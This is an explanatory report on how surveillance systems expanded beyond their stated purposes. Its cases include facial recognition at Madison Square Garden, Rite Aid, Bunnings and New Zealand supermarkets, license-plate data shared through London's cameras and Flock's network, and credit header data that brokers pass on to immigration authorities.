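Madison Square Garden, a New York arena whose operator also runs Radio City Music Hall and the Beacon Theatre, has used face recognition since 2018 (Cox, 2026, *Madison Square Garden Made Dossier on Activists Who Opposed Facial Recognition*). The company installed it to keep out people it considered dangerous, but added lawyers to the watchlist in June 2022 (Biometric Update, *NYC venue company MSGE loses bid to dismiss biometric privacy suit*). The ban covered every lawyer at a firm involved in a case against the company, even those not working on the case. That autumn, the company wrote twice to a firm that was suing one of the company's restaurants, saying that all the firm's attorneys were banned during the lawsuit (New York State Bar Association, 2022).

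Lane (2026) recounts in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* that staff at Radio City turned away a mother chaperoning a Girl Scout troop because she worked at a firm suing the company. The company could do this with its existing cameras by adding names to its list. The change fits Koops's definition of function creep fairly well, since a safety measure became a way to put pressure on opponents in court, although it was not entirely imperceptible because the company had told law firms about the ban.

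In data that hackers stole in 2026, Cox also found an internal file recording the social media accounts and public comments of three critics of the company's face recognition. The file is evidence of how the company regarded its critics, but it doesn't show that the company put their faces on the watchlist.

The lawsuits failed to end Madison Square Garden's policy of using facial recognition to bar certain lawyers. *Madison Square Garden's use of facial recognition technology to bar certain lawyers* (2023), from Georgetown's Free Speech Project, reports that a state judge found the policy violated New York civil rights law. ABA Journal's *Lawsuits challenging Madison Square Garden's lawyer ban are abating; only 2 remain* reports that an appeals court later reversed a judge's award against the company, and that only two of the suits remained by then.

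A federal class action accused Madison Square Garden of breaking a New York City law that forbids businesses to profit from selling or exchanging biometric data. The plaintiffs argued that the company shared face data with its software vendor and gained because its ban deterred lawsuits. A magistrate judge recommended in January 2024 that the case go ahead, but Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed it that May, according to Interleges' *Exclusionary Tech* (2025). ID Tech Wire's *Judge dismisses biometrics lawsuit against Madison Square Gardens* explains that he did not consider deterring lawsuits a direct profit from the data itself. Because the claim depended on profit, the change in what the company used face recognition for did not decide the case.

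In the last challenge, the state's liquor regulator charged the company with breaking its rule that license holders must admit the public, then dropped the charges in July 2026. Three venues paid $10,000 each over an unrelated paperwork violation (Kost, 2026: *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork*). The regulator said the deal did not endorse the ban and that it was reviewing whether its rules should cover such practices.

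New York's city council is considering a bill that would stop businesses open to the public from using biometrics to identify or verify customers. Customers could sue for up to $5,000 per intentional or reckless violation, as they can under Illinois's biometric privacy law. Lane reported that 28 of the 51 council members had sponsored the bill by August 2026, but that it still lacked the speaker's support. Unlike the current law, the bill would apply largely regardless of why a business scans customers, so it would stop stores from using watchlists against violent customers.

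### Rite Aid's false matches

The American drugstore chain Rite Aid limited its face recognition to preventing theft and other crime but still harmed customers, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. From at least 2012 until 2020, Rite Aid used the technology in hundreds of stores to find people it had judged likely to shoplift or commit other crimes. In December 2023, the FTC accused it of running the program covertly and without proper testing.

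Rite Aid filled its watchlist with tens of thousands of low-quality images from sources such as security footage and social media, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. The software produced thousands of false matches. It sometimes matched customers with suspects from thousands of miles away, which could hardly have happened if each store had kept its own list. Compliance Chief 360's *FTC Bans Rite Aid from Using Facial Recognition for Five Years* reports that the company also failed to monitor accuracy regularly or track how often matches were false.

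According to State AG Report, staff responded to these alerts by banning, publicly accusing, detaining or searching people. The FTC alleged that the system especially harmed Black, Asian, Latino and female customers. EPIC's *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* notes that Rite Aid also placed the system disproportionately in neighborhoods where non-white residents were the largest group. Even software equally accurate for everyone would therefore have exposed those residents to more false alerts.

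Rite Aid replied that it had run a pilot in a limited number of stores and had stopped before the FTC began investigating. The two sides settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It must also tell customers about any other biometric surveillance in its stores, and its chief executive must certify each year that it is complying.

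### Australia's exemption for unlawful activity

Australia's Privacy Act requires companies to get consent before they collect biometric data, except in "permitted general situations". One of these applies when a company has reason to suspect unlawful activity or serious misconduct related to its business and reasonably believes it needs the data to respond.

The hardware chain Bunnings scanned customers' faces in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021. Bunnings and the discount chain Kmart backed down after the consumer group CHOICE publicized the practice in 2022. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner ruled that Bunnings had broken the law. She found that customers had not consented and that the scanning went beyond the minimum reasonably needed, according to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*.

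In early 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal partly reversed her decision. It agreed that Bunnings had collected biometric data, however briefly it kept each face, so the company needed consent or an exemption. But the tribunal found that the exemption for unlawful activity applied. Bird & Bird's *Facial recognition and the Privacy Act* explains that a company must have evidence for its belief that face recognition is necessary, but need not prove that nothing else would work. The tribunal cited repeat offenders, the size and layout of the stores, and products such as axes that customers could use as weapons. It also gave weight to the company's limits on the data it kept.

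The tribunal upheld the findings that Bunnings had not properly informed customers and should have carried out a formal risk assessment. The commissioner did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she told retailers to treat the ruling as a case study "rather than a green light".

Bunnings announced in December 2026 that it would introduce face recognition in most of its Australian stores, starting in South Australia in February 2027, according to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026). This is good evidence that exemptions permit installation, the first premise of the argument about them. Bunnings had dropped the technology, won a ruling that the exemption covered it, and then went ahead. The company's own demand for the technology also mattered, since it had already installed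 face recognition in all its New Zealand stores by July (Bunnings, 2026).

The Kmart case may show how far the exemption extends. The commissioner ruled against Kmart in August 2025, and the tribunal will hold hearings in early 2027, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. Kmart used the cameras against refund fraud, so it may find it harder to make the argument about danger to staff that helped Bunnings win.

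Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch, an Australian advocacy group, warned that employers could also use face recognition to track workers' speed or toilet breaks. Bunnings says it will use the technology only for safety and to combat crime and theft. Sulston's concern is about a possible later use, but it is reasonable because staff pass the same cameras as customers.

### New Zealand's supermarket trial

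New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, recommended and monitored a trial of facial recognition by Foodstuffs North Island. The trial ran in 25 supermarkets from February 8 to September 7, 2024, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*. Scoop reported that a similar number of stores without the technology were to serve as a comparison group.

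The system scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting many shoppers more than once, and deleted 99.999 percent of them within a minute. Staff confirmed 1,208 of its 1,742 alerts, leaving 534, or about three in ten, unconfirmed. If the 25 stores had pooled lists of similar length, the software would have compared each face with about 25 times as many others, and the unconfirmed alerts could have grown to about 13,000.

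Supermarket staff using facial recognition approached nine people by mistake and asked two of them to leave, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025). The inquiry attributed all nine mistakes to human error. Separately, a woman wrongly ejected from a Rotorua supermarket took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, claiming the technology was discriminatory.

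Scarlatti, the analytics firm that evaluated the trial, estimated that serious harmful behavior fell by about 16 percent, or roughly 100 incidents (RNZ, 2024). The firm attributed about half of that fall to staff approaching people the system had flagged.

Webster found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. He called the intrusion high because the cameras collected every visitor's face, but said the safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level. The most important safeguards were quick deletion, separate lists for each store, checks by two people, and a watchlist limited to seriously harmful behavior. During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the threshold for an alert from 90 to 92.5 percent. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, before making the system permanent or adding stores, Foodstuffs had to bring its written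 rules into line with what staff actually did and keep reviewing whether the system was still justified. Webster also expected the company to monitor whether skin tone affected accuracy, because the developers had not trained the software on New Zealand's population.

Foodstuffs has since raised the match threshold to 93 percent. The system is still meant to stop repeat offenders, but its 2026 criteria include verbal abuse, damage to products and attempted theft of high-value items. These criteria are broader than those in Webster's summary of the trial, which emphasized violence. If managers interpreted "high-value" or "abusive" loosely, a store could add many more people to its watchlist without breaking the rules.

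### How strong is the retailers' evidence?

The New Zealand trial gives the best evidence that store watchlists reduce violence, but its design weakened while it was running. According to Sagen's critique for a civil liberties group, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, the comparison stores stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluators had to rely on a non-randomized comparison of how outcomes changed over time. As with the Croydon cameras, some of the reduction may have had other causes.

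The number of mistakes is also uncertain. Sagen counts 117 alerts where the checks failed or the store's notes were too unclear to tell whether they had. Calling all of them potential failures overstates the problem, because 70 of the notes do not show whether the person was a match or whether staff approached them. On the official figures, staff wrongly approached one person for about every 11 serious incidents prevented. If all 117 alerts had led to wrongful approaches, the ratio would have been about one to one. The evaluator thought face recognition most likely increased the chance of staff wrongly approaching someone.

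In later figures, Foodstuffs North Island estimates that its stores avoided 369 serious incidents between the start of the trial and early July 2026. It also reports reductions of 13 percent in serious harm and 23 percent in shoplifting. A watchlist cannot prevent a first offense, and repeat offenders accounted for 58 percent of recorded crime in the stores with face recognition. A 13 percent reduction is therefore plausible, but larger claims would need strong evidence.

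Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, says 90 percent of the people identified by the face recognition system it buys from Facewatch did not return, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). Some of them may have gone to steal elsewhere, and others might have stayed away without the system. The chain plans to expand from 55 stores to about 200 by the end of 2026, before Britain's planned code for private users is in place. SC Media also reports that a store wrongly ejected a shopper after an alert.

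Bunnings recorded 8,066 threatening or violent events in its Australian stores in 2025–26. This is why staff want protection, but the count doesn't establish whether face recognition would protect them.

Regulators mostly accept that violence in shops is serious, but they object that a store has to scan everyone to find a few people. The New Zealand trial made more than two million scans for each serious incident it prevented. Since the system deleted nearly all of them within a minute, the intrusion on most shoppers was small, and the benefit to staff probably justified it. That judgment would change if stores kept the images, or if a false match could bar someone from every supermarket in town.

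### Why some systems stayed narrow

Foodstuffs and Madison Square Garden each control their own watchlist, and both call their systems security measures. Foodstuffs lists people for what they did in a particular store, so staff need footage of an incident before they can add anyone. Madison Square Garden listed lawyers because of where they worked, which it could look up on a law firm's website.

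The laws also differed. In New Zealand, a regulator could ask whether the scanning was necessary for its stated purpose, and Foodstuffs had designed its safeguards with feedback from his office. New York City's law dealt with profit from the data, so a judge could find no violation even though the purpose had changed. Rite Aid's purpose stayed the same, but poor images and matches across distant stores led its system to flag people who had done nothing wrong, and a rule against new purposes would not have protected them.

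Face recognition has spread to more stores in New Zealand despite the country's limits on it. Besides Bunnings, Briscoe Group has tested it, and Woolworths began a trial at two Auckland supermarkets, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026). A privacy code for biometrics, in force since November 2025 for new systems, requires each company to show that its use is necessary and proportionate. Shoppers can now encounter face recognition at both of the country's big supermarket groups, which makes it harder to avoid by shopping elsewhere.

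## How did license-plate readers move beyond stolen cars?

Foodstuffs North Island deletes almost every shopper's face data within a minute. License-plate readers keep their records much longer, often for months. Police and other agencies in London and across the United States have found new uses for these records. London officials approved each new use in a signed document. In the United States, most new uses came about through sharing settings in a vendor's software, and several city councils learned of them only afterward.

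### London's congestion-charge cameras

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, uses plate-reading cameras to charge drivers who enter the city center. In 2004 it agreed to pass the camera data to the Metropolitan Police solely for national security, according to the Metropolitan Police Service's *Second Annual Report to the Home Secretary* (2011). The Data Protection Act 1998 restricted such sharing, but section 28 lifted many of the act's rules where national security required it. TfL would not rely on that section until a Cabinet minister confirmed in writing that the exemption was necessary.

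The home secretary signed the certificate on July 4, 2007. The certificate counted as conclusive evidence that police needed the exemption, so the data protection regulator could do little to dispute it. *Function Creep in London Congestion-Charge Cameras* (Schneier, 2007) noted that police had previously applied for the data case by case. Now they could see in real time when and where the cameras recorded each vehicle. In return, the head of the force had to report every year to the home secretary and the Information Commissioner.

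Days earlier, plotters had tried to blow up two cars in London's West End, and congestion-charge cameras had filmed the cars. Camden New Journal (2007) reported that the Home Office denied the certificate was a knee-jerk response, and the 2004 agreement supports the denial. The Home Office also promised that police would not use the data against ordinary crime. Liberty called the plan function creep. Schneier, an American security expert, bet that exceptions for routine police work would soon follow.

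Police seem to have kept to the stated purpose at first. Their own audit, in the report covering 2008–09, found that only authorized staff used the system, and only for national security. That category was broad and included "general intelligence gathering", and most details in the published report are blacked out. The police sent the report in February 2011, more than a year after the period it covered, and blamed the delay on a change of staff.

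In July 2011 the home secretary signed a new certificate that extended police access to the cameras of the Low Emission Zone, which charges polluting vehicles in most of Greater London. The Home Office's *Certificate issued under Section 28 of the Data Protection Act 1998* (2011), a letter to the force's counterterrorism command, again limited use of the data to national security. In emails that the Home Office released, the Information Commissioner's staff accepted the extension as proportionate but complained that the annual reports had not gone smoothly.

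License-plate readers came to be used against ordinary crime by a different route. In 2012 Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, proposed giving police general access to Transport for London's (TfL's) cameras. Building equivalent coverage would have cost the police almost £32 million, plus £4.6 million a year to run, according to the Mayor of London's *MD1439 Delegation to Transport for London*. The police set aside £185,000 for a public consultation and for road signs telling drivers about the plan. TfL had about 1,300 cameras, enough to triple the force's coverage, according to the Mayor of London's *Cutting crime with road cameras* (2014). These figures resemble the earlier cost example, in which a second use is worth the money only because someone else has already bought the cameras.

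TfL had no legal power to share the data for this purpose, so the mayor delegated to it his general power to promote London's "social development". He reasoned that preventing and detecting crime would contribute to that development. In surveys, eight in ten respondents supported the plan, and about half thought that police already had full access. The mayor's decision opened the data to ordinary police work in January 2015.

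This was close to a legislated extension, although an elected mayor approved it rather than a legislature. The 2007 certificate did not authorize it. The certificate might have helped indirectly, because people who believe that police already have the data have less reason to object to sharing it. But many respondents may have assumed that police can see any public camera, whether or not a minister had signed a certificate.

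In 2022 Sadiq Khan, Johnson's successor, replaced Johnson's decision with one that let police receive photographs showing each vehicle's make, model and color. The new decision also created a way for police to get access to the cameras of the Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ), a stricter pollution charge. TfL had installed about 800 new cameras in inner London for the ULEZ, according to the Mayor of London's *MD2977 Delegation to TfL to grant ANPRC data access to MPS*. The decision covers future road-charging schemes too, provided that police first assess the effect on privacy.

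The photographs give police more information about each vehicle, but they also protect drivers, because officers can use them to catch misread plates. A system that barely met the British accuracy standard of 95 percent could misread one plate in 20. The police system shrinks the photographs so that a driver's face is very unlikely to be recognizable.

Meanwhile, after TfL upgraded more than 700 camera sites in 2021, technical and governance problems cut police off from nearly all of them. TfL had supplied 75 to 80 percent of the Metropolitan Police Service's plate reads in London, according to the force's *DPIA relating to the re-integration of TfL data feeds* (2025). Police temporarily regained access to some cameras for the Queen's funeral and the King's coronation.

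By February 2026 police had congestion-charge data again but still had none from the ULEZ cameras, according to a deputy mayor's letter quoted in Thomas Turrell's *Use ULEZ cameras to tackle car theft, City Hall Conservatives say* (2026). Khan had told the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinizes the mayor, that police access to ULEZ data would require another impact assessment and a decision by him. Turrell, a Conservative member of the assembly, wants police to use the cameras against car theft, arguing that if cameras can tax drivers, they "can and should be used to cut crime". Here one accepted use has become the reason for another, which is the fourth premise of the argument about exemptions in practice.

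### How a Flock search travels

Unlike TfL's cameras, which have one owner, Flock's network connects the cameras of thousands of police departments. The company told Axios that it has more than 120,000 cameras in the United States. Like Denver's cameras, each one checks plates against hot lists and stores every record, whether or not the plate matches.

Most stored records concern people police were not looking for. The California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) examined four agencies, none of which used Flock. Los Angeles had stored 320 million images, and only 400,000 had produced an immediate match. The other 99.9 percent showed vehicles that were not on a hot list when photographed. Some of those images may have become useful later, because investigators search the archive for vehicles seen near a crime.

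The auditor found weak controls on these archives. None of the four agencies had audited its staff's searches. Los Angeles kept images for at least five years, and Sacramento County's sheriff shared images with more than a thousand organizations. In three of the four agencies, staff typically searched images no more than six months old, so keeping older ones added risk with little apparent benefit.

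About 13,000 people in the Los Angeles police could use the plate data. In London, about 80 specialist staff can search 12 months of records and about 220 others can search 90 days. Other officers send these staff a written request, which a supervisor checks.

An agency that uses Flock can open its records to a named agency, to agencies across its state or to a national pool. An officer elsewhere enters a plate or vehicle description, along with a reason, and the software searches every network open to that officer's department. The agencies that own the records do not review the request, because they gave permission when they turned sharing on. Agencies commonly search thousands of networks even without reason to think the vehicle has left the region, according to EFF's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters*.

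This design produces very large search counts. If 3,000 agencies shared with one another and each ran four nationwide searches a day, every city's log would show 12,000 searches a day, or about 4.4 million a year, though few of the officers would have any interest in that city. *I’m Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) reports that councilors in Syracuse, New York, demanded to know how police around the country had searched the city's data 4.4 million times. The total shows how often outside searches ran through Syracuse's records, but it is poor evidence that police elsewhere were watching Syracuse drivers in particular.

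The settings control which agencies can search, but not on whose behalf they do it. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, describes how a council member in Gig Harbor, Washington, asked what would stop nearby Puyallup from spreading Gig Harbor's data to all 593 networks it reportedly belonged to. Sharing with one department doesn't automatically let its partners search the same records. But an officer in Puyallup could run a search for one of those partners and pass on the result, and no setting in Gig Harbor would prevent it.

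### Immigration searches

Immigration agents have benefited from this gap. State and local police around the country searched plate data more than 4,000 times for immigration-related reasons between June 2024 and May 2025, according to logs from Danville, Illinois, reported by the magazine Reason. Illinois law prohibits the use of plate data for immigration enforcement. Many of the officers were searching on behalf of ICE, according to an overview from the ACLU of Maine. Each Danville search may also appear in the logs of other cities, including Denver's, so adding the cities' totals could count the same search several times.

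Some agencies gave the federal government direct access. The UW Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* reports that at least eight in Washington State enabled one-to-one sharing with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025. Police in Richmond, Virginia, had agreed to share data with the ATF, which investigates firearms and explosives crimes. In 2025 they found that the ATF had made immigration-related searches without telling the city, and they cut off its access. Richmond's case fits Koops's definition of function creep well, because the ATF used the data for a new purpose after the city had agreed to share it.

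Plate readers can also aid immigration enforcement through hot lists of wanted plates. The FBI distributes these lists under topics such as stolen vehicles and missing persons, and each agency selects topics from a menu in Flock's software. EFF found that one topic, "Immigration Violator", contains records that only ICE can enter. They include plates linked to administrative warrants, which ICE agents issue without a judge. When a listed vehicle passes, officers at an agency that has selected the topic receive an alert, but ICE does not. Police in Sparks, Nevada, had selected the topic while their public website named immigration enforcement as a prohibited use.

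An agency could use that menu to widen the purpose of its cameras without a new contract or a council vote. It may have selected the topic deliberately, or an administrator may have ticked every box during setup. Some of the thirteen agencies that had answered EFF's records requests had the topic disabled, but the sample is too small to show how many departments use the list. The same box covers both ordinary visa violations and people deported for serious violent crimes, whom many cities would want their police to find.

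A federal drug program, overseen by a White House office and with 33 regional offices covering all 50 states, offers another route. Documents obtained by 404 Media and the creator of a website that tracks Flock searches show that the program gathers data from local plate readers on federal servers, where other federal, state and local agencies can use it. Stanley (2026) warns in *Are Police in Your Community Laundering License Plate Data* that those agencies could include ICE. Georgia requires a city to sign an agreement before it operates readers along state roads, and 404 Media listed this requirement among the steps that feed local data into the program. A Georgia city could therefore turn off national searches in Flock's software and still send its records to the federal program.

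ICE also reads plates itself. *ICE License Plate Readers* (Immigration Analytics, November 2026) described an investigation that found officers scanning cars at random despite the privacy rules of ICE's parent department. Court records show agents on Long Island watching parking lots and checking the plates of cars there (Velásquez and Martinez, 2026, *ICE is arresting immigrants on Long Island by surveilling parking lots*). ICE also has a contract for nationwide plate data, which it was moving to extend. Closing one city's database would protect drivers from some searches, but agents would have other ways to look for them.

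### San Francisco's 299 searches

San Francisco shows how data can pass through several organizations without any of them checking whether the final user is allowed to have it. California law bars police from sharing plate data with agencies outside the state. According to Mission Local (2026), the city's police reported in June 2026 that an audit had found 299 improper searches by federal and out-of-state agencies over a year.

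The police had shared access with the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, one of about 80 US centers that pool information for law enforcement. The center shared access with the Western States Information Network, a federally funded group in Sacramento, so that the group could search at night. The network's analysts ran searches for agencies such as the Drug Enforcement Administration, the US Marshals, the Internal Revenue Service and Idaho's state police. The analysts reportedly didn't know that California law forbade these searches.

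The logged reasons ranged from homicide, kidnapping and sexual assault of a minor to theft and poaching. Many of the searches were therefore for ordinary police work, and the main change was who used the data. Police said neither ICE nor its parent department used it. That does not rule out a later transfer to ICE. The tax agency, for example, agreed in 2025 to share data with ICE and sent it the addresses of about 47,000 people.

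Police Chief Derrick Lew turned off the regional center's access when he learned of the searches. San Francisco's police had already let out-of-state agencies search their data 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025, and closing that earlier route had not secured the data. The police also said that federal agencies had sought data from hundreds of other departments. If so, the problem was statewide and San Francisco was the first to find it.

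### Abortion, protest and ethnicity

In 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched some 83,000 license-plate cameras across the country for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy, 404 Media reported. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Case records later made public showed that deputies had also opened a death investigation. Texas bans nearly all abortions, but the search covered cameras in states where abortion is legal. Cities there had bought the cameras to find stolen cars, and their residents had no say in how a Texas deputy used them.

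EFF also found that police had used Flock to look for protesters, and in some cases had targeted known activist groups. A search connected to a protest can be legitimate, for example if someone drives a car into a crowd, but searching for an activist group without a suspected crime is much harder to justify because it uses people's travel records to learn about their politics.

EFF's analysis of searches between June 2024 and October 2025 found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyped language about Romani people, often without mentioning a suspected crime. Search terms included "roma" and an ethnic slur, according to the analysis, which Techdirt republished. In the searches that mentioned no crime, agencies seem to have relied on ethnicity instead of suspicion. An investigator could defend an entry that described a particular suspect, but not one that only named an ethnic group.

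Other reasons that officers enter for their searches make it impossible to review whether the search was justified. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Chad Marlow of the ACLU has seen searches with the reasons "investigation", "hehehe" and "LOL". If the software accepts any text, a ban on the word "immigration" will mainly lead officers to type a different reason.

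### What caused each expansion?

The table sorts these cases by the direction in which the system expanded.

| Case | What expanded | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| London, 2007 | Purpose and users: from road charging to counterterrorism | Security exemption |
| London, 2011 | Place: Low Emission Zone cameras | Security exemption |
| London, 2015 | Purpose: ordinary crime | Open decision by the mayor |
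| London, 2022 | Analysis: vehicle photographs, with an option on more places | Open decision by the mayor |
| Danville's immigration searches | Purpose and users | Nationwide sharing, used contrary to state law |
| Immigration hot list | Purpose and people covered | Setting that each agency selects |
| Richmond | Purpose | Partner agency used its access for something else |
| Federal drug program | Users | Federal program, with a state condition in Georgia |
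| San Francisco, 2026 | Users | Access passed on by two intermediaries, contrary to state law |
| Texas abortion search | Purpose | Nationwide sharing |

Only the London certificates of 2007 and 2011 are security exemptions in the strict sense, and police seem to have kept to the purpose the certificates set while relying on them. TfL had already installed the cameras to manage traffic. American police generally needed no exemption because no rule required them to get a warrant. Where states had passed limits, as Illinois and California had, some agencies broke them or did not know about them.

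"Sharing default" describes the American cases only loosely. Flock says on its website that sharing with federal agencies is off by default and that ICE has no direct access to its systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants*. Even if both statements are true, local officers can still run searches on ICE's behalf. But Mountain View's police said that Flock had turned on nationwide access without their permission. In most of these cities, the records do not show whether an administrator chose a setting or left it unchanged.

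Misconduct by individual officers is a separate problem. *In August 2025, ICE authorized 2 units…* (Crow's Nest newsletter, December 2, 2026) listed three officers, one of them an Indiana state trooper, who had faced criminal charges or resigned over alleged misuse of plate readers. These cases, like that of the Kechi lieutenant who stalked his former wife, don't change what the system is for. But sharing plate data widely makes such misuse more dangerous, because a stalker can track someone who has moved to another state.

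### What police and Flock say in defense

The strongest case for the archives comes from serious crime. According to London's 2022 decision, plate data played a critical role in investigating every major terrorist incident in the previous seven years, and police use it in every serious-crime investigation in which a suspect is known or believed to have traveled by vehicle. Those claims show that detectives routinely consult the data, but not how many cases depended on it. Police lost most of their reads in the years after 2021 for reasons unrelated to crime, so researchers could help answer that question by comparing how often police solved vehicle-related crimes before, during and after the gap.

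San Francisco's police said the cameras had helped bring about a historic drop in violent and property crime during a staff shortage. As in Croydon, the drop has several possible causes. Publishing the audit is better evidence of the department's good faith. The department found the improper searches by checking its own system, disclosed them at a public meeting and closed the route that had allowed them.

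Flock's main reply is that its customers decide how to use its system. When Vice News asked whether police could use it for immigration enforcement, chief executive Garrett Langley said Flock "would not be in a position to stop them" where state law allowed it, Stanley recounts. Flock also told The Atlantic that it was the only major plate-reader company without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, Wilkins reports. By contrast, ICE was already using the plate database of Motorola, a Flock competitor, in 2019.

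Langley's answer works when one city controls its own cameras and searches. It is weaker for a shared network, because the city that owns a camera and the officer who searches its records may be subject to different laws. Even if Danville's officers followed Illinois law in every search, a department in another state could still search Danville's cameras for ICE. Flock is better placed than either department to prevent that because it runs the software both use, and it has already blocked some searches across state lines in California.

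## How does financial fraud data reach other users?

An American bank customer's address can reach an immigration agent through a credit bureau and a data broker. The address is shared as credit header data, the part of a credit file that identifies the person, such as name, address and Social Security number, without the payment history. San Francisco's license plate records also passed through two intermediaries before federal agencies searched them.

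### From a credit card to an immigration search

If a woman moves to a new apartment and applies for a credit card, her address could reach Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in five steps.

1. She gives the bank her name, address, date of birth and Social Security number. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), a 1999 law on financial companies, normally requires a bank to notify customers and let them opt out before it shares their private information with an unaffiliated company.
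2. The bank reports the new account to a credit bureau. One of the GLBA's exceptions frees such reports from the notice and opt-out rules, so she cannot refuse. The bureau adds her address to the header of her file.
3. The bureau sells the header to a data broker. Other exceptions, including one for fraud prevention, allow this without her consent.
4. The broker combines the header with other records, such as property and bankruptcy filings, and sells access to the resulting database.
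5. An ICE agent searches for her name and finds the new address.

404 Media documented this route in July 2026. When someone opens a credit card, Equifax and Experian, two of the three big American credit bureaus, pass the header data to the information company Thomson Reuters, according to Raw Story's *Privacy nightmare unleashed as Trump's ICE finds 'unregulated' way to track people* (2026). ICE can then get the data without a warrant (Toohey, *Open a credit card, and ICE learns where you live*, 2026).

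The fraud exception, in the U.S. Code's *Obligations with respect to disclosures of personal information*, covers sharing to prevent "actual or potential fraud, unauthorized transactions, claims, or other liability". The word "potential" means a company doesn't need to suspect anyone in particular. The same list allows disclosure for a "properly authorized civil, criminal, or regulatory investigation", and most deportation cases are civil. ICE could rely on this second exception instead, so abolishing the fraud exception might not stop its searches.

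The GLBA also limits reuse. A company that receives the data may pass it to a second company only if the bank could lawfully have given it to the second company directly. This works like a weak form of purpose limitation. It would stop a broker from selling the address to an advertiser, but not to a buyer that fits any exception on the list. The law also doesn't define when a government agency may have the data, as Senator Ron Wyden complained in 2021.

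### The searcher picks the purpose

Brokers present these exceptions as options for users to choose from. LexisNexis' *Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) Permissible Use Descriptions* lists the options for Accurint, the company's search service.

| Option | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Fraud prevention or detection | Actual or potential fraud, claims or other liability |
| Legal compliance | Meeting federal, state or local legal requirements |
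| Institutional risk control | Risk control programs that a company must run |
| Transactions authorized by the consumer | Carrying out or enforcing a transaction |
| Fiduciary capacity | Acting on the consumer's behalf |
| Legal or beneficial interest | People with such an interest relating to the consumer |
| Customer disputes | Resolving disputes or inquiries |
| Right to Financial Privacy Act | Law enforcement where other laws permit it, and public safety investigations |
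| No permissible use | Searches only data that the GLBA does not regulate |

Users who pick one of the first eight options can search the regulated data, and they vouch that their use is lawful. The choice, like the reasons officers type into Flock's software, is only as reliable as the person making it. A fixed menu prevents nonsense entries such as "hehehe", but it gives an auditor less to check than a case number would.

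Ellman (2023), writing for the credit bureaus' trade association, says that bureaus confirm that buyers want the data for a permitted purpose and forbid other uses by contract. These controls may catch a private investigator who lies about a client, but they do little to stop ICE from getting the data if the law permits its purpose.

### Utility customers and Equifax

In February 2021 The Washington Post reported that ICE had bought access to a Thomson Reuters service containing utility customers' records. The records came from the National Consumer Telecom & Utilities Exchange, through which phone, cable and energy companies share credit data on their customers. Equifax ran the exchange's database free of charge. In return, the exchange let Equifax resell header data on 171 million people and keep the revenue, according to a letter by Wyden (2021).

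Utility records are valuable because almost everyone, including people who avoid banks, needs electricity or a phone. Thomson Reuters said the records helped find "people who are not easily traceable through traditional sources", according to a letter from House Oversight Committee Democrats (2021). ICE reportedly paid $20.6 million for the company's CLEAR service between January 2017 and February 2021.

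Big utilities with seats on the exchange's board did not know about the sales until Wyden's office contacted them. This case fits Koops's definition of function creep better than most of the police cases do, because neither the customers nor the companies that collected their addresses had noticed the change.

After months of talks with Wyden's office, Comcast and AT&T pushed the exchange to act, and in October 2021 it told Equifax to stop selling the data. Equifax said the change would hinder its efforts to "protect against fraud", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, although it had also described the sales as serving law enforcement. Because the same data served both purposes, Equifax could cite one to defend the other.

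The victory was only partial, because brokers kept selling the records they already had, and Social Security numbers stay valid when people move. Thomson Reuters said it would look for another source, according to the *Coalition Letter to CFPB* (2023) from immigrant, consumer and privacy groups. The bureaus also kept selling headers from bank records. The exchange had changed its policy under public pressure, and no law prevented it or anyone else from resuming the sales.

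### The rule that the regulator withdrew

Wyden had asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, to require government agencies to get a subpoena or court order for header data. The CFPB instead turned to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets credit bureaus release a "consumer report" only for listed purposes, such as credit, insurance and employment, and gives people the right to see and correct it.

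Courts and the Federal Trade Commission had long treated credit header data as outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act, reasoning that a name and address don't show whether someone is creditworthy. In December 2024 the CFPB proposed to count header data as a consumer report if a bureau had collected it at least partly to prepare one, according to its *Fast Facts* (2024). Under the proposal, brokers could have sold the data only for purposes the Act permits. Fraud and identity checks tied to those purposes would have continued, including for loans, bank accounts, rentals and government benefits, according to the CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2024).

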